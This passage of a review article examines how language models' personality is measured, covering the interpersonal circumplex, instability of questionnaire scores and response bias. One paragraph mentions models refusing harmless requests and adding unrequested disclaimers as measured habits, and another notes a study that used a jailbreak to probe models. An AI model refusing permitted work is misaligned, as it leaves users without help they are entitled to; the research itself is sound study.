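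Another weakness is that every added token lowers a reply's summed score, which penalizes longer replies. Dividing by the number of tokens reduced the average correlation between the text profile and the PVQ-40 from 0.31 to −0.04, and for the BFI-44 from 0.26 to 0.17. This correction strengthens the claim that questionnaires and text disagree, but the text profile looks less reliable because its ordering of values depends so much on the scoring rule.

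"Generated text" is also a loose term here, because GPT-4o wrote the replies used to profile the models. For each query, the researchers sampled ten replies from the model and ranked them by probability together with GPT-4o's five. For both Gemma models, the most probable of GPT-4o's replies had a median rank of 11, behind all ten of the model's own. The profile therefore shows which of several unlikely replies Gemma assigns the highest probability, and its ordinary replies could express something else.

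Other studies suggest that the gap between self-report and behavior isn't specific to the Value Portrait replies. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues) reports that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality didn't match the behavior of 17 models in realistic tasks, and sometimes correlated negatively with it. The use of human questionnaires may not explain the gap either. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits peculiar to language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. The answers formed five highly reliable factors, but the gap remained.

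## Measuring dominance with the interpersonal circumplex

Unlike the tests described so far, the interpersonal circumplex has a scale for dominance alone, so it could show whether the rise in agreeableness after post-training reflects more warmth, less dominance or both.

No published study appears to have given a validated circumplex questionnaire to both a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Researchers have mostly used the circumplex to write personas for models and to score messages.

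### From Leary's circle to a 32-item test

The psychologist Timothy Leary described the circle in *Interpersonal Diagnosis of Personality* (1957) and divided it into 16 segments lettered A to P. Later questionnaires combined the segments in pairs, which is why the octants have names like PA and BC.

Jerry Wiggins developed the best-known questionnaire for the circle, the Interpersonal Adjective Scales. It has 64 adjectives, eight for each octant, and people rate how accurately each one describes them. Some adjectives are so unusual ("boastless", "unsparkling") that researchers often supply a glossary.

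Markey and Markey (2009), in *A Brief Assessment of the Interpersonal Circumplex*, replaced the adjectives with 32 short phrases from a free public collection of test items. Their test, the IPIP-IPC, has four items per octant, each rated from 1 to 5. Among 100 students, its scores correlated with those from the adjective scales at 0.82 for warmth and 0.75 for dominance.

The IPIP-IPC's four items for the dominant octant are about demanding attention, wanting to be the center of interest, talking most and speaking loudly. None is about leading or making decisions, so an assistant could score low on all four and still tell its users what to do.

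### Calculating the two axes

The scorer first averages the items in each octant and converts the result to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average in a reference sample. Each octant has an angle θ, measured counterclockwise from warmth at 0 degrees. The axis scores are:

dominance = 1/4 × sum of z × sin(θ)

warmth = 1/4 × sum of z × cos(θ)

For dominance, the octant at 90 degrees has a weight of 1, its two neighbors have 0.71, and the submissive octant at 270 degrees has −1. The scores in the table are invented.

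| Angle | Octant | IPIP-IPC item | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Warm-agreeable (LM) | "Reassure others" | 1.0 |
| 45° | Gregarious-extraverted (NO) | "Start conversations" | 0.5 |
| 90° | Assured-dominant (PA) | "Demand attention" | −0.5 |
| 135° | Arrogant-calculating (BC) | "Contradict others" | −1.0 |
| 180° | Cold-hearted (DE) | "Don't fall for sob stories" | −1.0 |
| 225° | Aloof-introverted (FG) | "Have little to say" | −0.5 |
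| 270° | Unassured-submissive (HI) | "Speak softly" | 0.5 |
| 315° | Unassuming-ingenuous (JK) | "Think of others first" | 1.0 |

Grouping opposite octants makes the arithmetic short:

warmth = 1/4 × [(1 + 1) + 0.707 × (0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 1)] = 1.03

dominance = 1/4 × [(−0.5 − 0.5) + 0.707 × (−1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1)] = −0.43

The angle is the arctangent of dominance divided by warmth, about −22 degrees (or 338 degrees). This respondent is warm and mildly submissive. The distance from the center, √(1.03² + 0.43²) = 1.12, measures how pronounced the style is. Markey and Markey multiply by 0.3 instead of 1/4, which makes both axis scores 20 percent larger but doesn't change the angle.

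The University of Idaho's *CSIE Scoring*, a script for a related circumplex questionnaire, also calculates how well the eight scores fit a smooth wave around the circle:

R² = 4 × distance² / sum of squared deviations of the octants from their mean

In the example, R² is 0.995, an almost perfect fit. This check is especially useful for language models, which sometimes agree with contradictory items. If a model strongly endorses both the dominant and the submissive items and is average on everything else, its dominance score is zero, the same as for a model with no leaning, but its R² is also zero, which reveals the contradiction.

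### Which response habits cancel out

If a model's tendency to agree with everything adds the same amount c to all eight z-scores, the dominance score changes by c/4 times the sum of the eight octants' sines. That sum is zero because the sines of opposite octants cancel. The cosines also sum to zero, so this tendency raises the average of the eight octant scores without changing the score on either axis.

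This protection is weaker in practice because the z-scores depend on human averages, which differ widely between octants. In Markey and Markey's sample of 501 adults, the average rating was 3.92 for the warm octant and 2.09 for the arrogant one. A model that answers 3 to every item is therefore far below the human average on the warm octant and far above it on the arrogant one. With the 1/4 formula and these norms, it scores −1.23 on warmth and +0.71 on dominance. A model that answers 4 to every item scores −1.08 and +0.62. Both models appear cold and dominant, although each gave the same answer to every item.

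This could produce a false result when comparing a model before and after post-training. If the base model answers 3 to every question and the instruction-tuned version answers like the average person, the tuned version scores zero on both axes. Post-training would then seem to have raised warmth by 1.23 and lowered dominance by 0.71, when it had only taught the model to respond to the questions.

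Using raw ratings instead of z-scores doesn't solve the problem. The base model would score zero on both axes, but the average person would score 0.79 on warmth and −0.48 on dominance, so the apparent change would still have the same direction.

Social desirability doesn't cancel out either, because it raises some octants and lowers others. Someone trying to make a good impression will claim to reassure people and deny having a sharp tongue, which raises the warmth score. On the IPIP-IPC, that person will probably also deny demanding attention, which lowers the dominance score. An assistant trained to sound considerate could therefore score as warm and submissive just by choosing socially desirable answers.

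One remedy is to write items that are neither flattering nor unflattering. Saucier and colleagues (2001) built scales of this kind in *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex*, and self-ratings agreed with peer ratings better than on more typical scales. The new scales also had a circular order, but they measure somewhat broader constructs than dominance and warmth, so they can't simply replace the interpersonal scales.

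### Where agreeableness and extraversion lie on the circle

Markey and Markey compared the circumplex with a Big Five questionnaire that 481 of their participants had also taken.

| Trait | Correlation with warmth | Correlation with dominance | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.54 | 0.51 | 43° |
| Agreeableness | 0.48 | −0.44 | 317° |

The two traits are almost at right angles, and each is about 45 degrees from the warmth axis. With all scores in standard deviations, a rotation of exactly 45 degrees gives:

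agreeableness = 0.71 × warmth − 0.71 × dominance

extraversion = 0.71 × warmth + 0.71 × dominance

Reversing the rotation gives the axes in terms of the traits:

warmth = 0.71 × (extraversion + agreeableness)

dominance = 0.71 × (extraversion − agreeableness)

A rise of one standard deviation in agreeableness can therefore mean quite different things, depending on what happens to extraversion.

| Change in agreeableness | Change in extraversion | Change in warmth | Change in dominance |
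|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1.41 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

Serapio-García and colleagues found that extraversion and agreeableness both rose after instruction tuning in Llama 2 and Mixtral. By this conversion, warmth also rose, but dominance could have risen or fallen, depending on which trait rose more. On TRAIT, Tulu 2's agreeableness rose and its extraversion fell, which looks more like the last row of the table. This comparison is only rough, because TRAIT's scores are percentages rather than standard deviations in a human sample.

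These conversions are rough. The two axes account for about 42 percent of the variance in agreeableness and 55 percent in extraversion, so they leave out much of each trait. Researchers also disagree about the angle. *PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses a rotation of only 22.5 degrees, which puts agreeableness nearer to warmth and extraversion nearer to dominance. At that angle, a rise of 1 in agreeableness alone implies a fall of 0.38 in dominance instead of 0.71.

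Anyone using the PsychAdapter formula should also check its labels. As printed, it reads:

extraversion = cos(22.5°) × warmth − sin(22.5°) × dominance

agreeableness = sin(22.5°) × warmth + cos(22.5°) × dominance

A person with a dominance score of 1 and average warmth would then score −0.38 on extraversion and +0.92 on agreeableness. That describes a domineering person as introverted and extremely agreeable, the opposite of the pattern in human data. Swapping the two trait names fixes the formula.

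### Giving a model a position on the circle

PsychAdapter uses this rotation to generate text. It is an add-on, less than 0.1 percent of the size of the language model, that feeds five personality scores into every layer. Vu and colleagues trained it on blogs and social media posts, using another program's estimates of the authors' traits. To generate text for a point on the circle, they converted the point to extraversion and agreeableness scores, set the other three traits to average, and had the model complete the phrase "I like to".

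PsychAdapter reports that the results matched theoretical expectations, so the mistake may be only in the printed formula. Two psychologists identified the intended level of individual Big Five traits with 87.3 percent accuracy, but that test didn't cover combinations such as cold and dominant. The paper shows that a model can write in a chosen style, but doesn't measure the model's default style.

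A prompt can also set a model's position on the circumplex. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over matters such as the price of a chair or the terms of a lease. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for its emphasis on warmth, and the researchers examined how warmth and dominance related to the outcomes.

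Warm agents reached more deals and left a better impression on the other side. When they reached a deal, warm agents claimed less of the value and dominant agents claimed more. The results suggest that the two axes capture a real difference in how agents perform, but the scores describe the prompts. The competition included the Interpersonal Adjective Scales, but the people who wrote the prompts filled them in, not the models.

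Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose a broader program of such experiments, with settings like "warmth = 50/100 and dominance = 50/100". They caution that the style an agent displays need not reflect the kind of stable disposition a human negotiator has, and that equal steps in a setting may not produce equal steps in behavior.

*Seamless Interaction* (2025), a large dataset of recorded dialogues between people, also used the circumplex's categories to write roles for the participants, such as a citizen who humbly raises a zoning complaint.

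### Scoring dominance in messages

Rating what a model writes avoids the problems of self-report, if the ratings are accurate. In *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of such ratings on 109 German messages like those doctors and patients exchange. Three people with a background in psychology rated each message for dominance and warmth, and the researchers used the middle rating as the target. Agreement between the raters was moderate, at about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

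The table shows how often several models came within one point of the target on an eleven-point scale. Each range covers a short and a long version of the prompt.

| Model | Dominance | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52–73% | 42–57% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 27–33% | 52–73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15–25% | 45–69% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, fine-tuned for the task | 62% | 23% |

GPT-4.1 was reasonably good at rating warmth but very poor at rating dominance, where its scores were off by about three or four points on average. A fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters did much better. The messages were short and in German, so the figures may not apply to long English replies. Still, a study that uses a model as a judge should check the model's dominance ratings separately, because a model that rates warmth well may still rate dominance poorly.

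Pielage and colleagues then built a virtual patient who wants an appointment and starts out dominant and uncooperative. Each axis has five levels, and each level has its own instructions for the model that plays the patient. After every message from the user, the system estimates the user's position on both axes, updates the patient's position and changes the instructions.

Forty people talked to the patient. Theory predicts that people respond to warmth with warmth and to dominance with submission. When users were friendly, the patient gradually became friendlier. Users were somewhat submissive at first, but most then settled at a moderate level of dominance, and the patient became less dominant over time.

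The patient's side of this pattern is largely built in, since the user's estimated position is a direct input to the patient's next position. The users' reactions are more informative, but GPT-4.1 mini scored them, and its dominance ratings were off by more than 2.5 points on average in the earlier test. The study demonstrates a training tool well but is only weak evidence about how people respond to a dominant chatbot.

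### Bem's sex-role scales

Of the questionnaires researchers have given to models, the Bem Sex Role Inventory from 1974 is the closest to a circumplex. It has 20 items on traits then considered masculine, such as "assertive" and "forceful", and 20 on traits then considered feminine, such as "gentle" and "compassionate". The masculine scale overlaps with dominance. The feminine scale overlaps with warmth, but it also includes "yielding" and "shy", so it mixes warmth with submissiveness.

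Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Who is ChatGPT?*, included the inventory in PsychoBench, a set of 13 psychological scales. They gave PsychoBench to five models, including GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2, and used 151 Canadian workers as the human comparison for the Bem scales. They also used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around safety training, to examine what they call the models' intrinsic natures. But a jailbreak doesn't undo the changes post-training made to a model's weights, so it can't replace testing the base model.

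*On the Psychology of GPT-4* (2024) reports GPT-4's scores on the inventory's seven-point scale at three temperature settings. They ranged from 5.00 to 5.40 on the masculine items and from 4.70 to 5.04 on the feminine items, close to human scores. A general tendency to agree would raise both scores, so the difference between them is more informative. The masculine score was higher by 0.16 to 0.50. That could reflect slightly more dominance or slightly less warmth, and without scores from GPT-4's base model, we can't tell whether post-training contributed.

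### Recognizing dominance in other people

Studies of how models judge people can't show how dominant the models themselves are. A model might recognize a bully in a story but never bully anyone, or write bossy replies without recognizing them as bossy.

The most relevant of these studies, *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)* (Tak, 2025), compares models at different stages of training. It tests them on nearly 26,000 invented events, each with an actor, an action and a recipient, as in "professor praising a student". The events vary in how positive, intense and dominant their elements are. The study compares the models' impressions with the predictions of Affect Control Theory, a sociological model of how people combine these elements.

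Most models based their impressions mainly on who the actor was and largely ignored what the actor did and to whom, while the theory gives much more weight to the action and the context. Post-training had inconsistent effects, making some models' judgments more extreme and moving others further from the theory's predictions.

Tak's essay describes the models as base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, DeepSeek and GPT-4. The abstract of *Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions* instead lists several preference-tuned relatives of Llama 3, with GPT-4 as a baseline, which is a looser comparison than matched pairs. Under either description, the results concern the models' impressions of professors and nurses.

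How a model perceives a prompt can still affect its behavior. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, trained simple classifiers to read a model's impression of a user's prompt from the model's internal activity. Those impressions predicted the quality of the reply and how much it hedged. Models were less consistent when asked to state their impressions, which is another reason to be cautious about questionnaires. The study measured only warmth and competence, not dominance.

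*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) comes closer to measuring behavior. It assigned agents high or low status and tested for effects seen in people, including differences in pronoun use, success at persuasion and compliance with harmful requests. The training stage made little difference to most of these effects, although preference tuning slightly strengthened the pronoun effect. This suggests that post-training may not change much about how a model acts out an assigned rank, but it leaves open how the model behaves when nobody has assigned it one.

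### A matched-pair test that would fill the gap

Two recent overviews are consistent with the absence of a matched-pair circumplex study. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) lists the Big Five, HEXACO (a six-trait alternative), the Myers-Briggs types and the Dark Triad as the scales researchers have used to study models' personalities. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) notes that the 16PF and the California Psychological Inventory, two older questionnaires that do have dominance scales, are rare or absent in this research.

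The IPIP-IPC is short and free, but it would need changes before being used with language models. Its instructions ask people to compare themselves with others of the same gender and age, and items such as "Love large parties" make little sense for a chatbot. The dominant octant also needs items about leading and making decisions. Researchers should try the revised version on people before giving it to models, so that they can tell whether poor results come from the items or from the model.

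In *Interpersonal Circumplex Octant, Control, and Affiliation Scales for the NEO-PI-R*, Traupman, Smith and colleagues (2009) evaluated six-item octant scales made from an existing Big Five questionnaire and found the expected circular structure in 301 married couples. The IPIP-NEO covers the same traits and facets, so a similar scoring key might let researchers first reanalyze answers that matched pairs have already given, before collecting new ones.

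A new study should give both models in a pair the same plain-text prompt and repeat the test in the instruction-tuned model's chat template. Each model should answer without a character description, to show its default position, and then with several hundred different descriptions, because testing whether the scales form a circle requires varied answers.

That test uses the correlations between octants, which should be highest for neighbors and fall steadily as the angle between the octants grows. Of the 28 correlations, eight are at 45 degrees, eight at 90, eight at 135 and four at 180. Each correlation should be higher than every correlation at a wider angle, which gives 288 predictions. The correspondence index is the number of correct predictions minus the number of wrong ones, divided by 288. Markey and Markey found values from 0.92 to 0.99 in four human samples. To calculate significance,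 they compared the result with the index values for all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight labels.

Statistical significance alone would be too easy a standard for a language model. If its answers reflected only a single dimension from friendly to hostile, with no information about dominance, the correspondence index would still be about 0.57, because friendly octants would correlate with each other and so would hostile ones. This is a realistic risk, since Zierahn and colleagues found that four of the Big Five traits behaved almost as a single trait across 244 models.

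The researchers should therefore also check for a second dimension. In Markey and Markey's first sample, the two main components had eigenvalues (a measure of how much variation each one explains) of 2.84 and 2.42, while the third had only 0.65. A model whose second component is weak has no usable dominance score, however good its warmth score is. The researchers could also use the method that Strack, Jacobs and Grosse Holtforth describe in *Reliability of Circumplex Axes*. It separates the variation due to the axes from a general factor that affects all items, so a tendency to agree with every item can't make the axes look reliable.

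Another useful control describes a character who takes charge but is neither kind nor unkind. The dominance score should rise while warmth stays about the same. If warmth falls sharply, the model is treating dominance as a form of hostility.

Subtracting one model's position from the other's makes sense only when both models in a pair pass these tests. A shift toward 0 degrees would mean the self-description became friendlier, a shift toward 270 degrees that it became more submissive, and a shift toward 315 degrees that it became both.

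The last step is to compare the scores with behavior. People who don't know which model wrote a text could rate both models' continuations of the same conversations for dominance and warmth. The conversations should include some in which the user asks for a decision and some in which the user insists on a bad plan, because a model can be equally warm in both kinds of conversation but take charge more readily in one.

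## PERSIST: how scores move when wording, order or context changes

A before-and-after difference between two models' scores means little if reordering the questions would have moved either score just as far. The largest study of this problem is PERSIST, which Tosato, Helbling and colleagues published in 2026 as *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. It covers 25 open models, from 1 billion to 685 billion parameters, and more than two million responses.

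Individual answers vary enough that a small rise in agreeableness under one prompt is weak evidence. A rise as large as the typical one in the matched pairs should be distinguishable from this variation once researchers average over a couple of dozen prompts. But PERSIST tested only instruction-tuned models, so how much base models' answers vary remains unknown.

### What PERSIST measured

The models answered the 71 items of the BFI and the SD-3 one at a time. The prompt told them they were taking part in a psychological evaluation and had to reply with a single number from 1 to 5. Tosato and colleagues tested each model with 250 random orders of the questions and, in another experiment, with 100 paraphrases of each question. Most experiments used a temperature of 0, which makes a model always choose its most likely answer, so the variation in those experiments came from the prompts and not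 from random sampling.

PERSIST's main measure is the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same question across runs. It shows how much answers to single questions vary, not how much trait scores vary. The paper plots agreeableness against model size but doesn't give the numbers, so any calculation for agreeableness has to use the number for all questions.

### Question order and paraphrase

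In models above 400 billion parameters, reordering the questions still produced standard deviations above 0.3. For comparison, a model that answers 4 in nine runs and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. The claim is based on very few models. The methods section lists only Llama 3.1 405B at that size for this experiment, although the charts also include DeepSeek V3.

Smaller models' scores varied more. Larger models also scored higher on agreeableness and the other favorable traits, and Tosato and colleagues point out that the two trends may be connected. If a model already gives a 5 to nearly every description of kind behavior, its scores have little room to vary.

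Question order affects a model's answers only when its earlier answers are in the context, so it has no effect when each question is asked in a fresh conversation at temperature 0. Studies that present each item separately, as Serapio-García's team did, avoid the order effect.

Paraphrasing produced about as much variation as reordering in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters, and more in the four larger ones (p < .01). The 2025 version of the paper shows that this test counted 284 questions, 71 for each of the four models, as separate observations. A signed-rank test with only one pair per model couldn't have given a p-value below .125. The result is therefore good evidence about these four models but weak evidence about large models in general.

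### Personas, reasoning and history

Personas changed average scores far more reliably than they changed variability. A teacher persona raised the favorable traits as a group, while antisocial and schizophrenia personas lowered them. A Buddhist monk persona made answers less variable, and the schizophrenia persona made them more variable. According to the abstract, "misaligned personas" led to higher variability, but in the 2025 appendix the antisocial persona, which fits that description best, had no significant effect on it (p = .26).

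Step-by-step reasoning usually made answers less consistent. Answers varied more between runs as OpenAI's GPT-OSS models reasoned for longer, and the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models varied more with reasoning than without it. These runs used a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models work poorly at 0. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification each time and then follows it to a different rating. This explanation fits the finding that, with more reasoning, most GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models gave their final rating a higher probability within a run, even as that rating varied more between runs. The 2025 version, which did not include GPT-OSS or Claude, found no significant increase in variation on the original questionnaires (p = .109).

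Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation history increased the spread across paraphrases in models below 50 billion parameters, sometimes greatly, and reduced it in the four larger models.

The researchers also rewrote the questionnaires for language models, in case items about human life were causing the instability. Scores on the new items varied about as much as scores on the old ones (p = .286). Some rewrites also changed which trait the item measured. "Is generally trusting", an agreeableness item, became "Tends to accept premises without question", which is closer to gullibility. "Has an assertive personality", the BFI's one direct item on dominance, became "Radiates a high degree of confidence", but a model can sound confident without taking charge.

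### How large a shift in agreeableness must be

PERSIST's figure for single questions has to be converted into a spread for the nine-item agreeableness score. If s is the standard deviation for one item, k the number of items, and r the average correlation between the items' deviations after reverse-scoring, then:

spread of the trait score = s × √((1 + (k − 1) × r) / k)

With s = 0.3 and nine items that vary independently, the spread is 0.3 / √9 = 0.10. If a prompt change moves all nine items together, the changes don't average out and the spread stays at 0.30. PERSIST doesn't report r, so the true spread could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30.

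Now suppose that both models in a pair have this spread and each answers under n prompt variants. The smallest shift that a study would detect 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, is:

smallest detectable shift = 2.8 × spread × √(2 / n)

With one prompt per model, that is 0.40 points if the items vary independently and 1.19 points if they move together. Solving for n gives the number of variants that each model needs:

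n = 15.7 × spread² / shift²

The table shows the results for item standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.6, where 0.6 is an illustrative value for smaller models. In each cell, the lower number is for items that vary independently and the higher number is for items that move together.

| True shift in agreeableness | Variants needed, item SD 0.3 | Variants needed, item SD 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 23 |
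| 0.25 | 3 to 23 | 11 to 91 |
| 0.10 | 16 to 142 | 63 to 566 |

The smallest numbers are slightly optimistic, because a researcher who uses only one or two variants can't estimate the spread from them.

Among the four pairs that Choi and colleagues tested, agreeableness rose by 0.24 in Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.90 in Gemma3-27B, with each score averaged over two orders of the answer options. If the item standard deviation is 0.3, the smallest shift detectable with two variants is between 0.28 and 0.84. The Gemma rise is above this range and the Qwen rise is below it. The thresholds may be higher for these models because both have far fewer than 400 billion parameters, but Choi and colleagues used probabilities instead of single answers, which probably removed some of the noise.

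Giving both models the same variants can reduce the number needed, because a wording that raises both scores equally does not change the difference between them. A correlation of 0.5 between the two models' responses to the wordings would halve that number, but whether a base model and its assistant respond to wording in similar ways is an open question. The base model's scores may also vary more, and the calculation would then have to include that larger variance. Han and colleagues found lower variability after instruction tuning on most of their measures, but not on agreeableness.

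A sensible procedure would be to run about 20 variants on both models, calculate the standard deviation of the differences, and use it to decide how many more to run. Repeating an identical prompt measures only sampling noise, so it doesn't count as a new variant.

### Three studies that found stability

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion about conversation history in *CAPE*. They gave seven models a 120-item Big Five test three times, changing one feature of the prompt each time, and counted the items on which all three answers matched. The table shows the percentage of matching items without and with the earlier questions and answers in the model's context.

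| Model | Items paraphrased | Options reordered | Instructions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 → 51 | 8 → 26 | 39 → 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 → 73 | 33 → 36 | 13 → 77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54 → 63 | 54 → 67 | 43 → 43 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54 → 85 | 45 → 91 | 53 → 33 |

History raised agreement in 26 of 35 comparisons across all seven models and five kinds of change. Sandhan and colleagues explain that earlier answers work as examples that the model continues.

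Model size explains much of the conflict between CAPE and PERSIST. Llama 3.1 8B is the only CAPE model known to have fewer than 50 billion parameters, and conversation history made it slightly less consistent under paraphrase, the same direction PERSIST found for small models. The order of the questions also matters. CAPE used the same order in every run, so the model had a similar pattern of answers to continue each time, whereas PERSIST's reordering gave it a different pattern in each run. When Sandhan and colleagues changed the order, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave clearly different profiles, while the GPT models' profiles stayed stable.

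The two studies also had similar results for reasoning. For the full-size DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, adding conversation history reduced the share of matching answers from 64 to 14 percent.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, report that models have a stable, reproducible personality under neutral conditions. They used a 60-item Big Five questionnaire with 12 items per trait, shuffled the answer options, and averaged five trials. The reliability coefficient, where 1 is perfect, was 0.96 for a single trial of Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.67 for GPT-4o-mini. When the five trials were averaged, all three coefficients were above 0.9.

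These results are compatible with PERSIST's. If each item has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the items vary independently, the average of 12 items has a standard deviation of 0.09, and the average of five such trials has one of 0.04. The same model could therefore look unstable in a study of single answers and very stable in one of averaged scores. Yu and colleagues also re-ran any assessment whose averaged reliability was 0.8 or less, which removes some of the instability they meant to measure.

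Scores were not stable in other contexts. When the prompt described a recent divorce, agreeableness fell by 5.6 points in GPT-4o-mini, or nearly half a point per item, and by more than 12 points in Claude Sonnet 4. But the prompt also told the model to immerse itself fully in the situation, so these shifts may reflect instruction-following more than an unstable trait. Scores also changed in two agent systems built on GPT-4o-mini, drastically in one of them.

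In the third study, *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 2,100 personal essays whose writers had known Big Five profiles. They then gave the models a questionnaire in three formats, with answers as numbers, phrases or letters. Fine-tuning lowered the variance of the answers by about 15 to 33 percent. In GPT-3.5, for example, the variance fell from 1.52–1.81, depending on the format, to 1.23–1.30.

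The paper calls its starting models "pre-trained", but they include GPT-3.5 Turbo and other instruction-tuned models, so this isn't a comparison of base models with assistants. The variance is also hard to interpret because Rajput and colleagues calculated it over 32 assigned profiles, one for each combination of high and low traits. A model that followed the profiles perfectly would answer 5 to an agreeableness item for half of them and 1 for the other half, giving a variance of 4. A lower variance could therefore mean that the fine-tuned model followed the profile less closely. The variances for the three formats moved closer together in three of the four models, which is better evidence of resistance to rephrasing, but this still compares only the spread of the answers, not the answers themselves.

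### Stable answers that measure the wrong thing

Averaging over more prompts reduces instability in a score, but it doesn't correct a stable error that all the prompts share. PERSIST's scale, for example, always ran from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement, so averaging over all 250 question orders would not remove any tendency a model had to choose high numbers.

Sandhan and colleagues showed how conversation history can create this kind of stability. They replaced every earlier answer with the neutral option, which models normally chose only two or three times in 120 items. The GPT models then chose it 30 to 35 times. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it for every item, so their answers were perfectly consistent but no longer depended on the questions.

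The same researchers checked whether models contradicted themselves on pairs of items, several of which directly concern dominance and agreeableness. Models gave matching answers to "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", as they should. They were much less consistent on opposites such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say", where a coherent respondent would agree with one and disagree with the other.

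In role-play, a model can become more consistent without becoming much more accurate. When GPT-3.5-Turbo played 32 fictional characters, adding conversation history raised the share of matching answers from 35 to 51 percent, but the model's score for agreement with human ratings of the characters rose only from 67.9 to 68.7. Random answers scored 67.4.

Fine-tuning on essays had a similar result. The tuned models varied less, but they reproduced the full assigned profile in at most 3 of 32 cases. Guessing would reproduce one on average. Gemma 7B reproduced 3 before fine-tuning and 2 after supervised fine-tuning.

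Two studies of simulated patients found the same problem outside the Big Five. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), scores on an eating-disorder questionnaire were higher than the published scores of the patients being simulated. The scores were nearly identical from one conversation to the next, but in four of five models they rose during a neutral nine-exchange dialogue.

*Stable Personas* (2026) compares self-reports of attention-deficit symptoms with observer ratings. Models without a persona rated themselves 14.7 on average. Models playing a person with moderate symptoms averaged 15.1, 19.3 or 21.1, depending on how the prompt described that person. The gap was much wider in the observer ratings, which were 2.2 for models without a persona and 13.4 to 17.6 for those playing a person with moderate symptoms.

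## Fifty-six models that answer toward one end of the scale

Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove a tendency to choose high numbers, but comparing answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items can reveal it. An agreeable person agrees that they respect others and disagrees that they contradict them, while a respondent who merely prefers high numbers agrees with both.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this difference to analyze the answers of 56 instruction-tuned models and 20,993 people. Most of the variation between models came from response bias, while people differed mostly because of their traits. This undermines rankings of assistants by agreeableness, but it is much weaker evidence about whether post-training makes a model more agreeable. Response bias of this kind is too small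 to explain the largest rises found in matched pairs, and social desirability is a more serious alternative explanation.

### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

The study treats each answer as the sum of a few parts:

x = m + k × (θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. θ is the respondent's trait level, and ε is random noise. b is the response bias, which raises every rating if positive and lowers it if negative, whatever the item is about.

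Averaging over enough items removes most of the noise. Before any reverse-scoring, the two averages are:

forward mean = θ + b

reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

The trait moves the averages in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction, so half their difference gives the trait and half their sum gives the bias:

trait = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − m

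A model that answers 4 to every agreeableness item gets a trait estimate of 3 + (4 − 4) / 2 = 3, the midpoint, and a bias of (4 + 4) / 2 − 3 = 1. On a test with only forward-keyed items, the same model would score 4 and look agreeable.

Sühr and colleagues measured the same bias earlier in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They scored all items in the direction of the trait, then subtracted the average for reverse-keyed items from the average for forward-keyed ones. The difference, which they call agree bias, equals 2b. It was close to zero in a sample of about a million people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In the newer study's units, the bias was 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two models.

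### What separates the models

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. Each model answered each of the 300 IPIP-NEO items in a separate conversation, at a temperature of 0.

They then correlated the forward and reverse means across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both means rise together and the correlation is positive. When there is little noise, a correlation of ρ implies that bias accounts for this share of the variation:

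bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

For agreeableness, the correlation was +0.61 in the models and −0.69 in people. Bias therefore accounted for about 81 percent of the variation between models and 16 percent between people. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent in models and 9 to 16 percent in people. The gap was smallest for agreeableness. Extraversion, which includes assertiveness, had the largest bias share in the models.

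Fifty-six models is a small sample for a correlation. The 95 percent confidence interval for the agreeableness correlation runs from 0.42 to 0.75, which puts the bias share between about 71 and 88 percent. Five of the models, including one with 30 billion parameters, gave the same number for every item. Excluding them lowers the correlation to 0.55 and the bias share to roughly 78 percent, so they aren't responsible for the result.

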